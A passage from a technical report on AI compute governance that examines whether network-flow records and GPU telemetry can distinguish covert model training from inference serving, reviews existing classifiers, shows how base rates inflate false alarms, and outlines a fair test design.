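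| Pipeline training and reinforcement learning | Direction, length of the cycle | Partner stability |
| Data-parallel training and reinforcement learning | Direction, length of the cycle | Partner stability |

A check on training is unaffected if the classifier confuses two kinds of serving or two kinds of training. The main risk is confusing hybrid serving with reinforcement learning, because in both cases the server sends one-way bulk traffic at nearly the same average rate. The time between weight updates also varies, so the correlation between the traffic readings and a time-shifted copy of them may be low. Equal burst sizes are probably a better clue. An inspector who removed every model-sized transfer in the second step would delete this clue and see almost no traffic from the server.

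Reinforcement learning also makes the correct classification less clear. If the weights pass along a chain of inference servers, those in the middle receive 260 GB and forward it to the same server each time, at regular intervals. Their direction ratio is about +0.02, so the procedure could classify them as training servers, although they only run inference. *Shift Parallelism* (2025), a paper on serving software, lists this work among the uses of inference systems. An agreement would have to specify whether such servers count as training servers.

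The procedure would also fail to classify some ordinary services. A coding-agent service that reads old caches from a shared store has a ratio near zero but no training cycle. Prefill is even harder to classify when the experts are spread over several servers. In the earlier example with DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, 96 percent of the bytes a prefill server sends are for the experts, which stay on the same servers. The traffic then resembles training in both its direction and its partners, and only the missing cycle distinguishes it.

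### Recovering jobs from flow records

*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest existing tool to this procedure. The tool reconstructs training jobs from switch flow records, so that engineers who run a shared platform can find slow jobs without seeing customers' code or settings. It has run on a production platform since October 2024.

The software first puts any two GPUs that exchange data in the same group. It then merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers, because traffic inside a server never reaches a switch. For each pair of GPUs, it uses changes in the intervals between flows to find the boundaries between training steps. It labels the pair as pipeline traffic if a typical step contains flows of only one size, and as gradient synchronization if the step contains several sizes. A final pass corrects the labels of pairs that looked like pipeline traffic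 but belong to a group that synchronizes gradients.

From one minute of records, the tool found 19 jobs on 2,880 GPUs, which the engineers confirmed with the users. Jiang and colleagues also tested it on five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, whose correct labels they knew. With one minute of records, it labeled every pair correctly, compared with 96 percent without the final pass. In another 1,024-GPU job, the reconstructed timeline was within 0.3 percent of the job's own logs.

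These are good results, but all the traffic came from training. The tool has no label for serving and treats every group of communicating GPUs as a training job. If it analyzed the four prefill and four decode servers in the dense case, it would probably combine them into one job. It would then label the transfers as gradient synchronization if the prompts differed in length, and as pipeline traffic if they were all the same length. Jiang and colleagues have shown that flow records contain enough detail to reveal how a training job works, but they didn't measure how often serving would be mistaken for training.

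Research on networks that carry both kinds of traffic doesn't give one either. *MoSE* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,024 groups of GPUs joined by optical links that an operator can rearrange. In one setting, 410 groups did prefill, 410 did decode and 204 did training, and 70 percent of the flows were cache transfers. Direct links between prefill and decode groups lowered the paper's measure of average path congestion for cache transfers by 91 percent.

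The simulation can't test a classifier, because it assigned each flow to serving or training in advance, gave all flows the same size and left out timing. Its cache transfers follow an assignment of prefill and decode groups that stays fixed for a while, whereas its training flows connect random pairs of training groups. That difference would mislead a classifier, because real training jobs mostly have fixed partners too. Yang and colleagues chose random pairs to stress the whole network. An inspector could still ask which arrangement of links the operator had selected. The answer would show what the cluster mainly does, but it wouldn't rule out training, since a fifth of the simulated groups were training even when the network was set up for serving.

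Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, studied traces of training and inference at scales of up to 4,096 GPUs to learn how much each workload depends on the network's speed and delay. Such traces would be good for testing a classifier.

### Measuring the GPU instead of the network

Most work on detecting hidden training uses signals from the GPU itself. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) reports 98.2 percent accuracy in telling training from other work, based on 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Its classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The inputs are nine built-in counters read once per second, including power, temperature, memory use and traffic on the PCIe connection between the GPU and the rest of the server. The classifier wrongly flagged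 3.06 percent of the non-training samples as training.

Rahman and Tajdari never used more than one eight-GPU server, and they name multi-user serving as a gap in their data. Their results therefore don't cover disaggregated serving across several servers. Such a service could cause problems for the classifier because a prefill GPU normally sends its cache to the network card over the PCIe connection, so the traffic counter would probably show a pattern that was absent from the training data.

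Prefill also resembles training in how many calculations the GPU performs per byte it loads from memory. Rahman and Tajdari checked 286 configurations of non-training work, and 35 percent fell within the range for training. Some types of prefill matched training almost exactly, while decode stayed limited by memory. A server that does only prefill lacks the decode phases that would distinguish it from training. The classifier uses changes over time to separate workloads that overlap in this way, but nobody has shown that this works for a machine that runs prefill all day.

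*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) comes closer to this case. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200 and recorded its current in 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models it was not trained on. All the inference samples were prefill-style passes without decode, at the same batch size as training. Training is distinguishable mainly by the weight update at the end of each step, when the current is much quieter.

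This result suggests that a power probe could supply the extra evidence when network traffic is ambiguous. But the test used a single GPU with models of at most 21 billion parameters and prompts of 512 tokens, and no cache left the machine.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe but didn't need examples of AI training. The check learns the current pattern of the declared work (decode, prefill and idle time) and raises an alarm when the current differs from that pattern. On one H200 with a small model, it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. When Kimpson left prefill out of the reference recordings, the check flagged every sample of prefill. A traffic check of this type would probably flag cache transfers too if its reference recordings contained none.

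*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes earlier classifiers that combined network bandwidth with power draw and processor use to identify AI training with 95 percent accuracy. These classifiers separated training from other computing in cooperative cloud environments, which is easier than separating it from prefill.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a classifier confuses KV-cache transfers between servers with training traffic. An operator may also disguise its traffic, and accuracy on cooperative workloads doesn't measure how well a classifier would recognize disguised ones.

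### Why a small error rate causes many false alarms

Suppose an inspector monitors 4,000 serving servers and 40 that secretly train a model, and the classifier classifies each server once a day. No error rates exist for cache traffic, so this example uses the rates from Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier, which caught 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work.

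| | Servers | Alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly training | 40 | 40 |
| Serving | 4,000 | 122 |
| Total | 4,040 | 162 |

Only about a quarter of the alarms are real, whereas 97 percent of the samples that the classifier flagged in Rahman and Tajdari's data were training. The classifier is the same in both cases, but 62 percent of their runs were training, compared with 1 percent of the servers here. An accuracy figure is of little use to an inspector without this proportion, which is called the base rate.

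A continuous monitor has the same problem. Kimpson had a single false alarm in 8.8 hours. If each GPU had false alarms at that rate, the 32,000 GPUs in 4,000 servers would set off about 3,600 per hour. This estimate is rough because it is based on one event, which is compatible with anything from about 90 to 20,000 false alarms per hour.

False alarms in a real data center would also be unevenly spread. If a classifier mistakes a coding-agent service with a shared cache store for training, it will probably flag most of that service's servers every day. The inspector could then resolve all of those alarms with one investigation, which is much less work than investigating 122 unrelated ones. But the operator may change the software a month later, and the inspector would then have to investigate again.

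Classifying groups of servers instead of single servers would also reduce false alarms. Flow records show which servers exchange data, and a large training run needs many servers. If the 4,000 serving servers form 50 groups, the same error rate would produce one or two false alarms per day. Whether a classifier would have the same error rate for groups is unknown.

### What a fair test would need

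The test workloads should include cases the classifier is likely to get wrong. Testing it only on ordinary chat and ordinary training would overstate its accuracy.

| Workload to record | Why it belongs in the test |
|---|---|
| Dense, hybrid and latent-attention models with varied prompts | Ordinary cache transfers at high and low volume |
| The same prompts with layer-wise streaming and with pull transfers | Software settings change the timing |
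| Coding agents with a shared cache store | Balanced traffic without training |
| Prefill with experts on several servers | Balanced traffic and fixed partners without training |
| Documents of equal length, all sent to one decode server | Regular traffic and a fixed partner without training |
| Pipeline and data-parallel training with different batch sizes | Ordinary training at different volumes |
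| Low-communication training | Little traffic and long intervals |
| Reinforcement learning with one and with many training servers | Training with one-way traffic |
| Model loading, checkpoints and idle time | Traffic that belongs to neither class |

A test could make its serving traffic more realistic by taking arrival times and prompt lengths from real request logs and replaying them on any model. Moonshot and Microsoft have both published such logs, and *Inference-Aware Congestion Control for Distributed MoE Inference* (2026) cites both.

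A reasonable minimum for the test would be sixteen servers with eight GPUs each, connected through at least two leaf switches. Half of them could serve while the other half train, which would show whether the classifier still works when both kinds of traffic share the network. The test should include at least two GPU generations and network cards from two manufacturers, since both affect traffic timing.

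Calabria and colleagues have already worked out some of the details for their draft benchmark of inference networks. They measure from the sending network card's port to the receiving card's port, which leaves out traffic inside the server, and they ask for random, bursty and recorded request arrivals. Their minimum of 60 seconds per trial is too short for a classifier, because a single training step in the example above takes 69 seconds. Ten steps take about 12 minutes, and ten of Yao and He's weight updates take nearly four hours.

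The testers should read each card's counters every millisecond and collect flow records at the leaf switches. They can then thin the readings to one per second or one per minute to measure how much accuracy drops with slower monitoring. Counters for one whole pod aren't enough when a job spans several. In *SAKURAONE*, one job ran across two pods, but counters were available for only one, so the study captured only part of the job's traffic.

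To find out whether the classifier works on unfamiliar models, the testers have to keep some models out of its training data, as Gargiulo and Kulp did. They should also hold out at least one serving program and one training program. All recordings from a single run must go into either the training data or the test data, not both, because neighboring windows are nearly identical.

The results should give the error rate for each workload, with "more evidence" as a separate outcome. Suppose 5 percent of the recordings come from coding agents with a shared cache store, and the classifier gets all of these wrong and everything else right. Its overall accuracy would be 95 percent, but it would be useless for that service. The testers should also report the accuracy of a classifier that uses only volume, to show whether the other features add anything.

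A test of this size can show which workloads the classifier confuses, but not that false alarms are very rare. Keeping false alarms to at most one per day across 4,000 servers requires a rate of no more than 0.025 percent per server per day. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 12,000 independent trials without an error. The 20 trials that Calabria and colleagues require would only show that the rate is below about 14 percent, even with no errors. A pilot in a cooperating data center with 4,000 inference servers would produce 12,000 server-days of data in three days, but the inspector couldn't count these as independent trials because many of the servers would be running the same software.
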